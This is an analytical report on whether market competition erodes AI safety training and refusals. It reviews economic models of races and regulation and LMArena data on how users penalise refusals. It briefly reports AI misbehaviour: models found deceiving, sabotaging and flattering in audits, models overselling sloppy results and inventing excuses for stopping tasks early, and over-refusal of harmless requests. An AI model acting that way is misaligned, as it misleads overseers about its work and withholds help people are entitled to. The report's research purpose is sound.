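# Whether safety training in AI models can be relied on when their developers compete for customers

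## The argument and what would count as evidence for it

In safety training, a developer changes an AI model's own behaviour so that it declines harmful requests or limits its help with them. The companies that sell general-purpose language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, largely decide for themselves how much of this training to do, and they compete for the same customers. Some people argue that this competition will erode safety training because customers will leave models that refuse requests and move to rivals, until the models on sale comply with nearly every request. The argument's form comes from the economics of product safety. It is rather hard to test because it combines several claims about customers, companies and harm, and because people draw at least four conclusions from it.

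### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, which doesn't train it to refuse requests consistently. Developers usually add that tendency in two steps. They first show the model many example requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it produces similar answers. Then the model writes several answers to the same request, and people, or another AI model following written principles, rate them. A separate reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. Raters can make the model more likely to refuse by preferring a refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, or less likely to refuse by marking down a refusal to explain how bleach works.

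Developers largely choose how often a model refuses, and they can choose differently in the next release. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) compared models on politically sensitive requests and found no link between a model's size and how often it refused. A small Llama model refused most, and Mixtral 8x7B, whose developers had probably applied no explicit safety tuning, was among those that refused least.

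*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) distinguishes refusals that uphold safety or ethical standards from technical denials. A technical denial, such as "I cannot see today's prices", reports a lack of ability or information. Only safety refusals, which cite harm or policy as the reason, matter to the argument about competition.

A user might ask a model, "How do I get into a locked phone without the passcode?" and add that the phone belongs to his former partner and that he wants to read her messages. Safety training is meant to make the model decline, and explaining the method would be harmful compliance, which means fulfilling a request that counts as harmful under the developer's own policy or a test's criteria. If the user had instead written that he had forgotten the passcode to his own phone, declining would be over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless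 request. With neither addition, the request is dual-use, because the same answer would help a locked-out owner or a stalker and the model can't tell which one is asking.

Developers also protect their products with system-level safeguards outside the model's weights, such as input and output filters, identity checks and account suspensions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists training methods under the development of safer models, and content filters and user monitoring under control during deployment. Because each layer has weaknesses, the report suggests that preventing some harms may take several layers at once.

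It is often hard to tell from outside whether a refusal came from a model's training or from something added around the model, such as a filter. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that ostensibly the same model moderates content differently on its public website and through the interface that other companies' software uses, which suggests that something besides the model's weights affects moderation. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research questions, 2,218 of 2,223 strict refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy in a few standard wordings. The paper considers this pattern consistent with a filter, though training that rewards a stock phrase could presumably produce it too. The difference matters because a developer could loosen the training and tighten the filter at the same time. A test of the finished product would then show no change,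 even though the training itself provided less protection.

### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Customers prefer a model that does what they ask to one that refuses.
2. Customers can switch to another model at little cost.
3. Developers follow revenue, so a developer that loses customers through refusals will retrain its model to refuse less.
4. Much of the harm from compliance is an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither seller nor buyer, so neither party to the sale has much financial reason to prevent it.
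5. Refusals therefore shrink, and each developer's cut adds to the pressure on the others.

A simple inequality makes the role of the externality plain. A developer that cares only about profit will comply with a given kind of request when

*r* > *s* × *h*

where *r* is the revenue it would lose by refusing, *h* is the expected harm from complying, and *s* is the share of that harm that comes back to the developer as lawsuits, fines or lost reputation. Competition raises *r*, because a customer who meets a refusal has somewhere else to go. For a harmless request *h* is zero, and the developer gains by complying whatever *s* may be. For a dangerous request *h* is large and everything turns on *s*. A developer that had to pay for the whole harm would turn down almost any sum to help with a weapon; one that pays for hardly any of it might not. Proof that competition removes needless refusals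 is for this reason weak evidence that it removes refusals of dangerous requests.

No single kind of study can test every premise of the argument. User ratings are evidence of what customers prefer. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) found a marked refusal penalty, meaning a loss in user preference when a model refuses a request, though the penalty was smaller for highly sensitive requests. Ratings don't show whether customers actually switch, which would require comparing market shares and contracts before and after a model became stricter or looser. It also matters who the customer is, because the employee whose request fails is often not the person who signs the contract.

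Evidence for the premise about revenue would have to come from inside companies, from their product decisions and written policies. Some policies weigh a developer's own risks against those of its rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives reasons why that practice could erode safety standards. Court rulings, insurance terms and regulation are relevant to the externality because they determine how much of the harm the developer bears.

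Experiments that simulate commercial pressure need more careful interpretation. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) tested how eight models behaved when commercial aims conflicted with user safety. Such a test shows whether a finished model's training withstands a commercial instruction, but the argument depends on whether the developer would retrain the model for commercial reasons.

Finally, measuring successive models tests the conclusion directly, but a falling refusal rate would not prove that competition had weakened safety training. Developers may have become better at teaching models to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

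### Where the argument comes from

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave the fullest early statement of the argument as it applies to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They begin with the case in which markets work. If buyers know and care how safe a product is, they pay less for an unsafe one or do not buy it, which gives the seller a reason to invest in safety. Reputation, lawsuits and the threat of regulation add to this incentive.

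They then explain why these incentives may be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and waiting for failures to reveal the danger is a poor strategy if a failure could be irreversible. Developers may also misjudge the risk themselves. Much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. A faulty brake endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car, and a biased tool that a court buys to help decide who stays in jail before trial harms the accused.

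Askell and her co-authors argue that competition makes matters worse because speed is worth more in a race. A company that spends less on safety to move faster can expect to improve its position at its rivals' expense, which gives them a reason to cut safety spending too. If they all do so, they end up in roughly the same positions as if none had, but with riskier products. Askell and her co-authors note that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early but do not race to the bottom in this way. The most plausible explanation, they argue, is that regulation, liability and market forces have made drug companies bear more of the cost of safety failures.

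They do not treat every such contest as harmful. A price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but consumers mostly benefit. Pollution has the same structure, but it harms the public. The contrast applies well to refusals. Competition can push companies to stop refusing harmless requests, which benefits users as a price war does, or to help with dangerous ones, which harms the public as pollution does.

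The reasoning changes in two ways, however, when it is applied to refusals instead of races. Askell and colleagues write mainly about the time that testing adds before a launch. A refusal costs a developer sales after the launch, which is closer to another cost they mention briefly, the revenue a company forgoes when it declines to build a lucrative but harmful system. They also count the difficulty of switching among the rewards for being first, whereas the argument about refusals needs switching to be easy. If customers rarely switched, the race to launch would be stronger and the pressure to comply with their requests weaker. The 2019 paper is also explicitly about pessimistic scenarios in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues treat companies as profit-seekers in order to study a kind of worst case, not because they find that description plausible.

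Bengio and colleagues cautiously make the same argument in 2026. They write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when a system helps someone make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm falls on the victim and is not reflected in the product's price. Developers that spend heavily on reducing risk, or delay a release for more testing, may fall behind faster, less careful competitors and lose market share. Bengio and colleagues find "limited evidence" that voluntary safety measures, the main remedy companies have offered so far, are effective in the long term. They also report that companies have fulfilled earlier commitments unevenly, and that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to check whether existing practices reduce risk. This evidence is too thin to support confidence that voluntary restraint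 will last, but it does not show that restraint has failed.

The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), raised the same worry but also gave a reason to doubt it. It cited early commercial airlines, which sometimes cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares low, but noted that the threat of reputational damage from a risky release could be a stronger incentive than short-term competition. Experts are similarly divided. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant expected the pressures once seen in the car and chemical industries to apply more strongly to AI. Another participant's comments suggested that developers would want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and could form a mutual insurance company through which to police one another. These are opinions, and the disagreement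 between them depends on how much of the harm from a disaster developers expect to bear themselves.

Most of this literature concerns safety spending in general. For instance, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) restates the race-to-the-bottom argument and adds that customers struggle to judge how safe an AI system is and may put features and performance first. Refusals make that problem worse, because customers see each refusal immediately but almost never see the harm it prevented.

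*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, to estimate how often users choose to make risky requests and which model they prefer given that it might refuse. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but still held larger market shares because their answers were better. However, their refusals allowed lower-quality open-source models to compete for risky requests, when they could not easily compete for others. The estimates are based on choices made on a comparison site, where switching models takes no effort, so they don't directly measure what paying customers do. Still, they are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a refusal loses the customer permanently. The market may instead split, with strict models serving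 most requests and permissive ones serving the rest.

### Four conclusions that need separate tests

People who accept the premises often move without notice between four predictions of very different strength.

| Conclusion | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Over-refusal falls | Successive models from competing developers refuse the same harmless requests as often as before, or more often |
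| Refusals of dangerous requests fall | Successive models, tested without outside filters, refuse a fixed set of dangerous requests as often as before, or more often |
| All leading models end up complying with nearly everything | A leading developer goes on refusing a substantial share of dangerous requests for years and keeps its customers, although permissive models of similar quality are on sale |
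| At least one good model complies with nearly everything | Every model close to the best refuses dangerous requests, and those with downloadable weights still refuse after users have altered them |

A fall in over-refusal is the least surprising of these and the least informative. Customers and developers both want it, and no third party loses by it. Even a monopolist would have some reason to fix a model that refuses harmless questions about bleach. Tests also disagree about which requests are harmless. If a new model answers more dual-use questions about viruses, the same answers will count as less over-refusal on one test and more harmful compliance on another.

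A test has to report each category of dangerous request separately, because the prediction could be right for one and wrong for another. A developer might loosen its limits on sexual content, where demand is large, but keep them on biological weapons, where demand is small and a disaster would ruin its reputation. An average over both would hide this difference.

The claim that all leading models end up permissive is a prediction about the long run, so evidence from a single point in time can't confirm or refute it. A developer that is strict today may loosen next year. The phrase "nearly everything" also needs a numerical threshold before anyone can check the claim. The strongest evidence against it would be a developer that stays strict and prospers for long enough that the predicted loosening no longer seems merely delayed.

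The claim that at least one good model complies is much weaker, and it could be true with little or no competition. It would take only one developer who dislikes refusals on principle, or one open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download and alter) from which a user has trained the refusals away. Yet for some harms this claim matters most, since a person who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that complies. It can also be true while other models remain strict, as in the split market that Kireyev and Vitorino describe, where the permissive model handles the risky requests.

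### The case that competition improves behaviour

Anthropic has long maintained that the market can instead favor safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the way the company competes could set off a "race to the top" on safety. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, gave the commercial reasoning more bluntly in a remark quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*: "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" As Anthropic executives, both have an obvious interest in the claim being true.

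*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the case from outside the industry. Rinehart argues that pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. His main evidence is Petri, an Anthropic auditing program that holds realistic, multi-turn conversations with a model to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and help with misuse, while a second model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has said that Petri gave his team its first alignment metric "to hill-climb on", meaning a score to improve step by step. Misalignment scores fell substantially at Anthropic over 2025, and Google and OpenAI also made progress. Rinehart connects this to the political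 scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies find safety more by trial and correction than by prediction. On this view, a company finds and corrects problems by continuing to release and audit models, and loses that opportunity if it stops.

The improvement may well be real, but Rinehart does not show that competition caused it. Competition would most naturally have this effect if models that behave badly sold poorly, but he offers no evidence on sales. He also does not separate competition from other possible causes, such as researchers' convictions or fear of regulation. He concedes that xAI is "a different story altogether", which is a problem for his argument because xAI sells into the same market. He also acknowledges that the trend might not survive the next large gain in capability.

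His evidence also covers more than refusals. Deception, sabotage and flattery mostly harm the person using the model, who has good reason to prefer a rival without these faults. When a model helps with misuse, the user gets what they asked for and someone else is harmed. Competition could therefore reduce the first kind of failure while increasing the second, and a score combining the two would show progress throughout.

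Progress is incomplete even on the failures that customers experience. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws mostly on work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that oversell sloppy results and invent excuses for stopping before a task is done. It adds that the writer's way of working, often on harder tasks, probably makes these faults more common or easier to see.

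## Economic models of competition and safety

Economists examine arguments like this one by writing down what each seller would earn under every combination of choices. They then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no seller could earn more by changing only its own choice. The example below is original to this report and uses invented numbers.

Two equal sellers offer AI models. Ordinary requests, which any model answers, bring in 90 units of profit, which the sellers split equally. Another 10 units come from risky requests, which a strict model refuses and a permissive one answers. If only one seller is permissive, it collects all 10 units, and if both are, they collect 5 each. Each permissive seller also bears an expected cost, *L*, from lawsuits and lost reputation.

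If its rival is strict, a seller earns 45 by being strict and 55 − *L* by being permissive, so permissiveness pays when *L* is under 10. If its rival is permissive, the choice is between 45 and 50 − *L*, and permissiveness pays only when *L* is under 5. The outcome therefore depends on *L*:

- If *L* is under 5, both sellers are permissive.
- If *L* is between 5 and 10, one is permissive and the other strict, because the risky business covers the cost for one seller but not for two.
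- If *L* is above 10, both are strict.

Adding sellers would not necessarily change this. With *L* at 8, a second permissive seller would collect 5 and pay 8, so only one of ten sellers would be permissive. With *L* at 3, three would be.

The split depends on treating *L* as a fixed sum, as the damage from a single scandal might be. If the cost grew with each risky request answered, a seller with half the risky business would bear half the cost. The two sellers would then either both be permissive or both be strict.

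The analysis so far assumes that a seller who refuses a request loses only that request, but an annoyed customer may also take the rest of their business elsewhere. Suppose that a permissive seller also takes 6 units of ordinary profit from a strict rival, and that *L* is 8. One seller's profit is then as follows.

| | Rival is strict | Rival is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is strict | 45 | 39 |
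| Seller is permissive | 53 | 42 |

Permissiveness earns more in both columns, so both sellers choose it and earn 42 each. They would have earned 45 each if both had been strict, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The 6 units raise the thresholds from 5 and 10 to 11 and 16; without them, the same *L* would have left one seller strict. Whether competition leads sellers to refuse less thus depends heavily on how much ordinary business they lose along with the requests they refuse. Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates, in which lower-quality open-source models competed mainly for risky requests, suggest that the amount could be small.

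The table leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose answering the risky requests does 80 units of harm to people who are neither sellers nor buyers. Two permissive sellers together earn 84 while outsiders lose 80, and two strict sellers earn 90 while outsiders lose nothing. The sellers would make the same choices if the harm were 8,000, because their profits include *L* but not this harm. A single strict seller would not protect outsiders, since its rival would answer all the risky requests. In this example, *L* must exceed 11 before either seller becomes strict, and 16 before both do.

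Whether the sellers would want a binding rule also depends on *L*. When *L* is 8, a rule that made both sellers strict would raise each one's profit by 3. When *L* is 3, each earns 47 by being permissive, so both would have reason to oppose the same rule. Companies that bear little of the harm therefore have little reason to ask for regulation.

### When accidents cost the seller money

The example assumes that strictness loses sales. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) starts from the opposite case, in which unsafe behaviour costs a company money and safety training reduces that loss. One provider develops an AI model, and several firms, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots, build competing products on it. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can train the model further on its own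 data, or pay the provider to do more general safety training.

The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each downstream firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Each company foresees the later steps, so Tsoy solves the game from the last one back. Leaving aside the access fee, a firm's cost per unit of output is

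*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *k* is the firm's own safety training and *n* is the provider's, both counted in training examples. The cost *a* would remain even with a perfectly trained model, while *b* sets how expensive accidents are when training is thin. The exponent β governs how fast accidents fall as examples accumulate. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples suit a particular product less well than the firm's own. If ρ were one half, 100 of the provider's examples would be worth 10 of the firm's.

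At the third step, each firm has a target for total training and does whatever part of it the provider has not done. If the provider trains more, the firm trains correspondingly less, and it does no training once the provider's alone exceeds the target. The target is higher when accidents are more expensive and when a cut in unit costs adds more to the firm's profit.

Competition affects investment in safety through that gain in profit. An agency that reduces its accident costs can sell more, and some of the extra sales come from other agencies. Those sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so downstream firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. In Tsoy's formulas, a saving in unit costs is worth (2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as much to the firm as to the industry. Here *m* is the number of firms, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures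 how readily customers substitute one firm's product for another's. With five firms and γ at one half, the ratio is about 2.3. The chance to take a rival's business therefore pushes firms towards safety in this model, although it pushed sellers towards permissiveness in the two-seller example.

This compares what firms do with what would be best for their industry. More competition does not always produce more safety, because it also reduces each firm's output and profit, and therefore what the firm gains by preventing accidents. With two firms, the formulas imply that the training target falls as the products become more alike, until γ, which measures their similarity, reaches two thirds. The target then rises a little but stays below its level when the products do not compete at all. Adding firms also lowers the target, but with enough firms total investment grows again, because the provider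 does more training when that training serves many customers at once.

The provider may still invest too little, because its training benefits every firm but bargaining gives it only part of the gain. If firms pay by subscription and are still adding training of their own, and ρ is one half, a provider with half the bargaining power would choose a quarter of the investment that would maximise industry profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they each negotiate separately with the provider.

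Tsoy also considers what happens if the provider becomes liable for accidents. Dividing existing liability between the provider and the firms changes only the fees, because the provider passes its share on to the firms. Adding new liability gives the companies more reason to prevent accidents but leaves them less profit to protect. Investment rises if training can prevent most accidents, and may fall if it can't.

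These results are encouraging about errors that embarrass a company, but much less informative about refusals. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors whose frequency falls predictably with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks.

A more serious limitation is that safety investment in this model never makes the AI less useful. Tsoy assumes that the balance between safety and usefulness has already been set to minimise costs, and that further training only brings the AI closer to that balance. The argument about refusals concerns where the balance is set. If costs were lowest with an AI that answers nearly everything, more investment would make it do so more reliably.

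The main model also has only one provider, so no developer can lose a customer to another. Tsoy sketches the case of several providers in an appendix. Each downstream firm pairs with a provider, perhaps at random. When they bargain over the fee, the firm can threaten to move to another provider, which would accept a fee that just covers its running costs. This case requires some obstacle to switching, such as money already spent on software for one provider's model, because otherwise providers would undercut one another until none made a profit. The threat to leave gives the firm more bargaining power but doesn't enter the formulas for investment, so Tsoy concludes that safety investment stays the same and only the fees fall.

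The set-up nearly guarantees this reassuring result, so it may not hold generally. Providers compete only on fees, and firms pair with them before any provider has decided on its training. A developer therefore cannot win customers by loosening its AI model, which is what it would do according to the argument about refusals. The sketch also appears to leave out an effect within the economic model itself. A provider's return on safety training grows with the number of firms it serves, so it would have less reason to invest if rivals left it with fewer. The downstream firms would make up the difference as long as they were still training towards their own target.

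Tsoy's treatment of open-weight models is inconsistent. In the appendix, Tsoy first states that their availability changes only the firms' bargaining position, not investment, but a few lines later gives a generally lower level of total investment than before, because no provider is training on everyone's behalf. The lower level may apply to firms that adopt an open-weight model instead of using it as a bargaining threat, but Tsoy does not draw that distinction.

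### Companies held to different standards

Tsoy's firms all face the same accident costs, but in practice a famous company usually has more reputation to lose than an unknown one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how this difference affects competition between an incumbent and a new entrant. In its model, each company labels some of its data with the best answers for performance and the rest with the best answers for safety, then fits a linear regression, which is a simple stand-in for a language model. The two kinds of label differ, so a company that uses more safety labels ends up further from the best-performing answers. Each company must keep its safety violations below a threshold to avoid reputational damage, and the incumbent's threshold is stricter because regulators and the public watch it more closely.

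Under these assumptions, an entrant with no safety constraint and a finite amount of data can overtake even an incumbent with unlimited data, because the incumbent's safety labels hold its performance below the maximum. The entrant needs less data when the incumbent's safety standard is stricter and when safety and performance conflict more.

If the incumbent's data are limited, the entrant's advantage appears only once the incumbent is large. Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate this with an exponent estimated from real language models. At first, the entrant's data must grow in proportion to the incumbent's. In a middle range, when the incumbent's data increase sixteenfold, the entrant's need to increase only eightfold. Beyond that range, further increases in the incumbent's data hardly change how much the entrant needs.

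An entrant that must also meet a safety standard can still enter the market if its standard is looser than the incumbent's. But the data it needs rises steeply as the two standards converge. If the performance advantage from the looser standard is halved, the entrant needs about 8 times as much data, or at least 15 times as much when the advantage is already small.

This model is closer to the argument about refusals than Tsoy's, because here safety does make the product less useful. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for dangerous information. They warn that greater scrutiny of dominant companies can encourage new competitors but lead to "a race to the bottom for safety". Their model supports only the narrower claim that a company with a looser standard can enter the market and outperform a stricter one. Both standards are fixed in the model, so neither company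 lowers its own.

The two-seller example gives a similar result if *L* differs between the sellers. If the well-known seller faces an *L* of 12 and the newcomer an *L* of 3, with 6 units of ordinary profit still at stake, the newcomer is permissive and earns 58. The well-known seller loses business but stays strict, because it earns 39 that way and would earn 38 by matching the newcomer.

Jagadeesan and colleagues' model of entry leaves out much that could change this result. It assumes that every user picks the AI model with the best overall performance, and it does not cover whether the entrant survives in the long run. An entrant that grows would presumably attract the scrutiny its larger rival already faces and be held to a stricter standard.

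### Rules that fall on only one company

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how, when regulation treats companies differently, a weak rule for one can reduce another's safety effort. In their basic model, a general-purpose developer first brings a technology to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and may make it safer. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company pays for its own safety improvement, and the cost rises with the square of that improvement.

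Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, and the remaining numbers in the model are set to 1. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, which it already exceeds. Because the specialist must now meet this floor even without the developer's help, the developer contributes nothing. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, the specialist's drops from about 0.19 to almost zero, and the product's safety falls slightly, to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level has this effect in every version of their basic model in which both companies receive part of the revenue.

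Floors for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Without the rule, both companies would gain if they promised each other to invest more and kept their promises, but the specialist would have reason to break its promise once the developer had invested. In the two-seller example, both sellers would also gain from a rule that bound them both when *L* is 8.

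In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces safety investment as long as the companies stay in the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' earlier model to that model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason. Tsoy's downstream firms already make up for a developer that does too little, up to their own target, so a minimum standard below that target changes nothing. The downstream specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model adds the same improvement whatever the developer has done, until a minimum standard requires it to make up the shortfall. A developer could exploit such a standard by selling access to a lightly trained model and leaving its business customers to add filters.

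The benefit of a joint rule depends on the assumption that revenue rises with safety. This is reasonable for a medical chatbot that must not give wrong doses, but much less so for refusals that paying customers do not want. Companies would profit from a joint rule requiring such refusals only if competition had already pushed them to comply with the requests when doing so cost more than it earned, as in the two-seller example.

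### Races for speed

Other economic models concern how quickly developers advance when moving fast is dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises several of these and adds another. According to Gan, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) show how the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety, and Jensen and colleagues (2023) study the price of computing power and subsidies for safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low and do not race when it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

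Gan asks how much of the incentive to race comes from competition itself. In the main scenario, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to put into research that makes AI more capable. Faster research brings profits forward but leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and each month a developer arrives ahead of the others improves its chance of winning.

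Gan calculates how much one more month of waiting would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted the delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Developers under a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, while a racing developer would require about 8.3%. The 8.3% figure has three parts.

| Reason for not waiting | Formula | Size |
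|---|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | *r* | 0.25% |
| Shared hazard: the developer ignores what its speed could cost its rivals | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50% |
| Contest: a head start takes the prize from rivals | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.5% |

In these formulas, *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. A rule common to all developers removes the shared-hazard and contest parts, because it accounts for their combined losses and moves all their arrival dates together.

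In this scenario, the racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A shared rule would extend this to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6%. These figures are illustrative and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers put half their computing power into research. The contest's large share in the table therefore comes mostly from the calibration, as Gan acknowledges.

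How much the contest matters also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, while removing it after the shared-hazard problem eliminates only 39%. With a starting probability of 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%. The general finding that competitors move faster than they jointly would like is more robust than any of these percentages.

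Restraint by a single developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers slows to the pace the common rule would set, the other two reduce the share of their computing power that they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one the common rule would bring.

### Which race results apply to refusals

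Gan holds safety effort fixed and leaves revenue from customers out of the developers' payoff, so the race has no direct equivalent of a sale lost through a refusal. The logic of the contest still applies. A developer that wins customers by complying with more requests takes some of them from rivals, and it loses that gain once the rivals do the same. In the two-seller example, the sellers compete in this way for the 6 units of ordinary profit. If the rival is permissive and *L* is 8, being permissive leaves a seller 3 units better off when those 6 units are at stake and 3 units worse off when they are not.

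The assumption of a shared hazard applies less well here. In Gan's model, developers hold back partly because a catastrophe would destroy their businesses. When someone uses an AI model to defraud a stranger, the developer may lose nothing, so it has even less reason for restraint than a developer in Gan's race. A disaster large enough to discredit the whole industry is closer to Gan's case, but even then, being strict does not protect a developer from the damage caused by a rival's disaster.

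A developer may also do less good by refusing requests than by slowing its research. In the race, each developer's research carries its own risk, so a developer that slows down removes some of the danger. But a refusal prevents nothing if the user can take the request to an equally capable, more permissive model.

Gan finds that each additional developer strengthens the incentive to race. With two developers, each requires a 5.0% reduction in hazard before it will wait a month, and this rises to 8.3% with three developers and 10.6% with four. The finding does not apply directly to refusals, because when a developer that refuses a request loses only that request, demand for risky requests can support only a limited number of permissive sellers, however many others are in the market.

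When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the developers respond by racing faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. A developer with a better filter could similarly respond to the extra protection by loosening its model's training.

In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published all its findings, nobody could get ahead, and the race would slow to the common pace. Publishing an AI model's weights, however, lets users train away its refusals.

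Competitors can also monitor and respond to one another more easily when they compete over refusals than when they race. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities suggests that this could matter a great deal. Anyone can send a rival's public model a list of risky requests and count the refusals, even if the rival's research is secret. Developers can also revise their refusals with every release, whereas a race may produce one lasting winner. Repeated contact of this kind can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma.

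Suppose the two sellers choose again every quarter, with *L* at 8 and the 6 units of ordinary profit at stake. Each stays strict until the other turns permissive, and then turns permissive for good. A seller that turns permissive first earns 53 instead of 45 in that quarter, a gain of 8, and 42 instead of 45 in every later quarter, a loss of 3. Staying strict is the better choice if the seller values a unit of profit next quarter at more than 8/11, or about 73%, of a unit today.

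An established company presumably values the next quarter's profit more than that, but a start-up that needs customers to survive the current quarter might not. The threat also would not restrain a newcomer with little reputation to lose, which could prefer to be permissive even if its rivals followed. An explicit agreement might be firmer, but Gan notes that even regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Mutual restraint also would not cover changes that rivals cannot observe, such as a shift from training to filters.

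## How users respond when a model refuses

In the two-seller example, the outcome depended on how much ordinary business a strict seller lost along with the requests it refused. User studies provide only indirect evidence of that loss. They measure how much people dislike refusals and which kinds they dislike most, and some test whether a refusal lowers people's opinion of a model's other answers.

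### Votes between anonymous answers

Much of the evidence comes from the comparison site LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. The site chooses two models at random, and visitors vote for one or declare a tie. It reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't affect the choice.

Pasch analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single request with no follow-up. To find refusals, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and labelled 3,500 answers by hand. Each label recorded why the model held back (safety or lack of ability) and whether it refused outright or gave a disclaimer and then attempted the task. Answers that cited both reasons were labelled as safety. Pasch then used these labels to train a smaller language model, which classified all roughly 100,000 answers.

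| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won when paired with a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Safety disclaimer, then an attempt | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer, then an attempt | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Safety refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

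Safety refusals won 8% of their comparisons overall, but only 4% of those against a normal answer. Many of the ties presumably occurred when both models refused. Disclaimers hurt a model's results much less than refusals did, so voters seem to mind a warning far less than a missing answer.

The labels are reasonably sound. One person wrote them all. GPT-4 Turbo, working from the same categories, agreed substantially with them, and when Pasch rechecked 50 disagreements, he upheld the human label in 49. The trained classifier put 88% of test answers in the right category. Safety refusals are so rare that mislabelling even a small share of normal answers as refusals would dilute the category and probably make the measured penalty too small.

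When Pasch also adjusted for which models were competing, how the opposing model responded, and how long and relevant the answers were, a safety refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. Users therefore seem to object to more than the missing answer. Pasch suggests that a safety refusal, unlike a technical one, implies a judgement of the person asking. The way models word their refusals may add to this effect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 responses, found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds and shift the blame onto the user.

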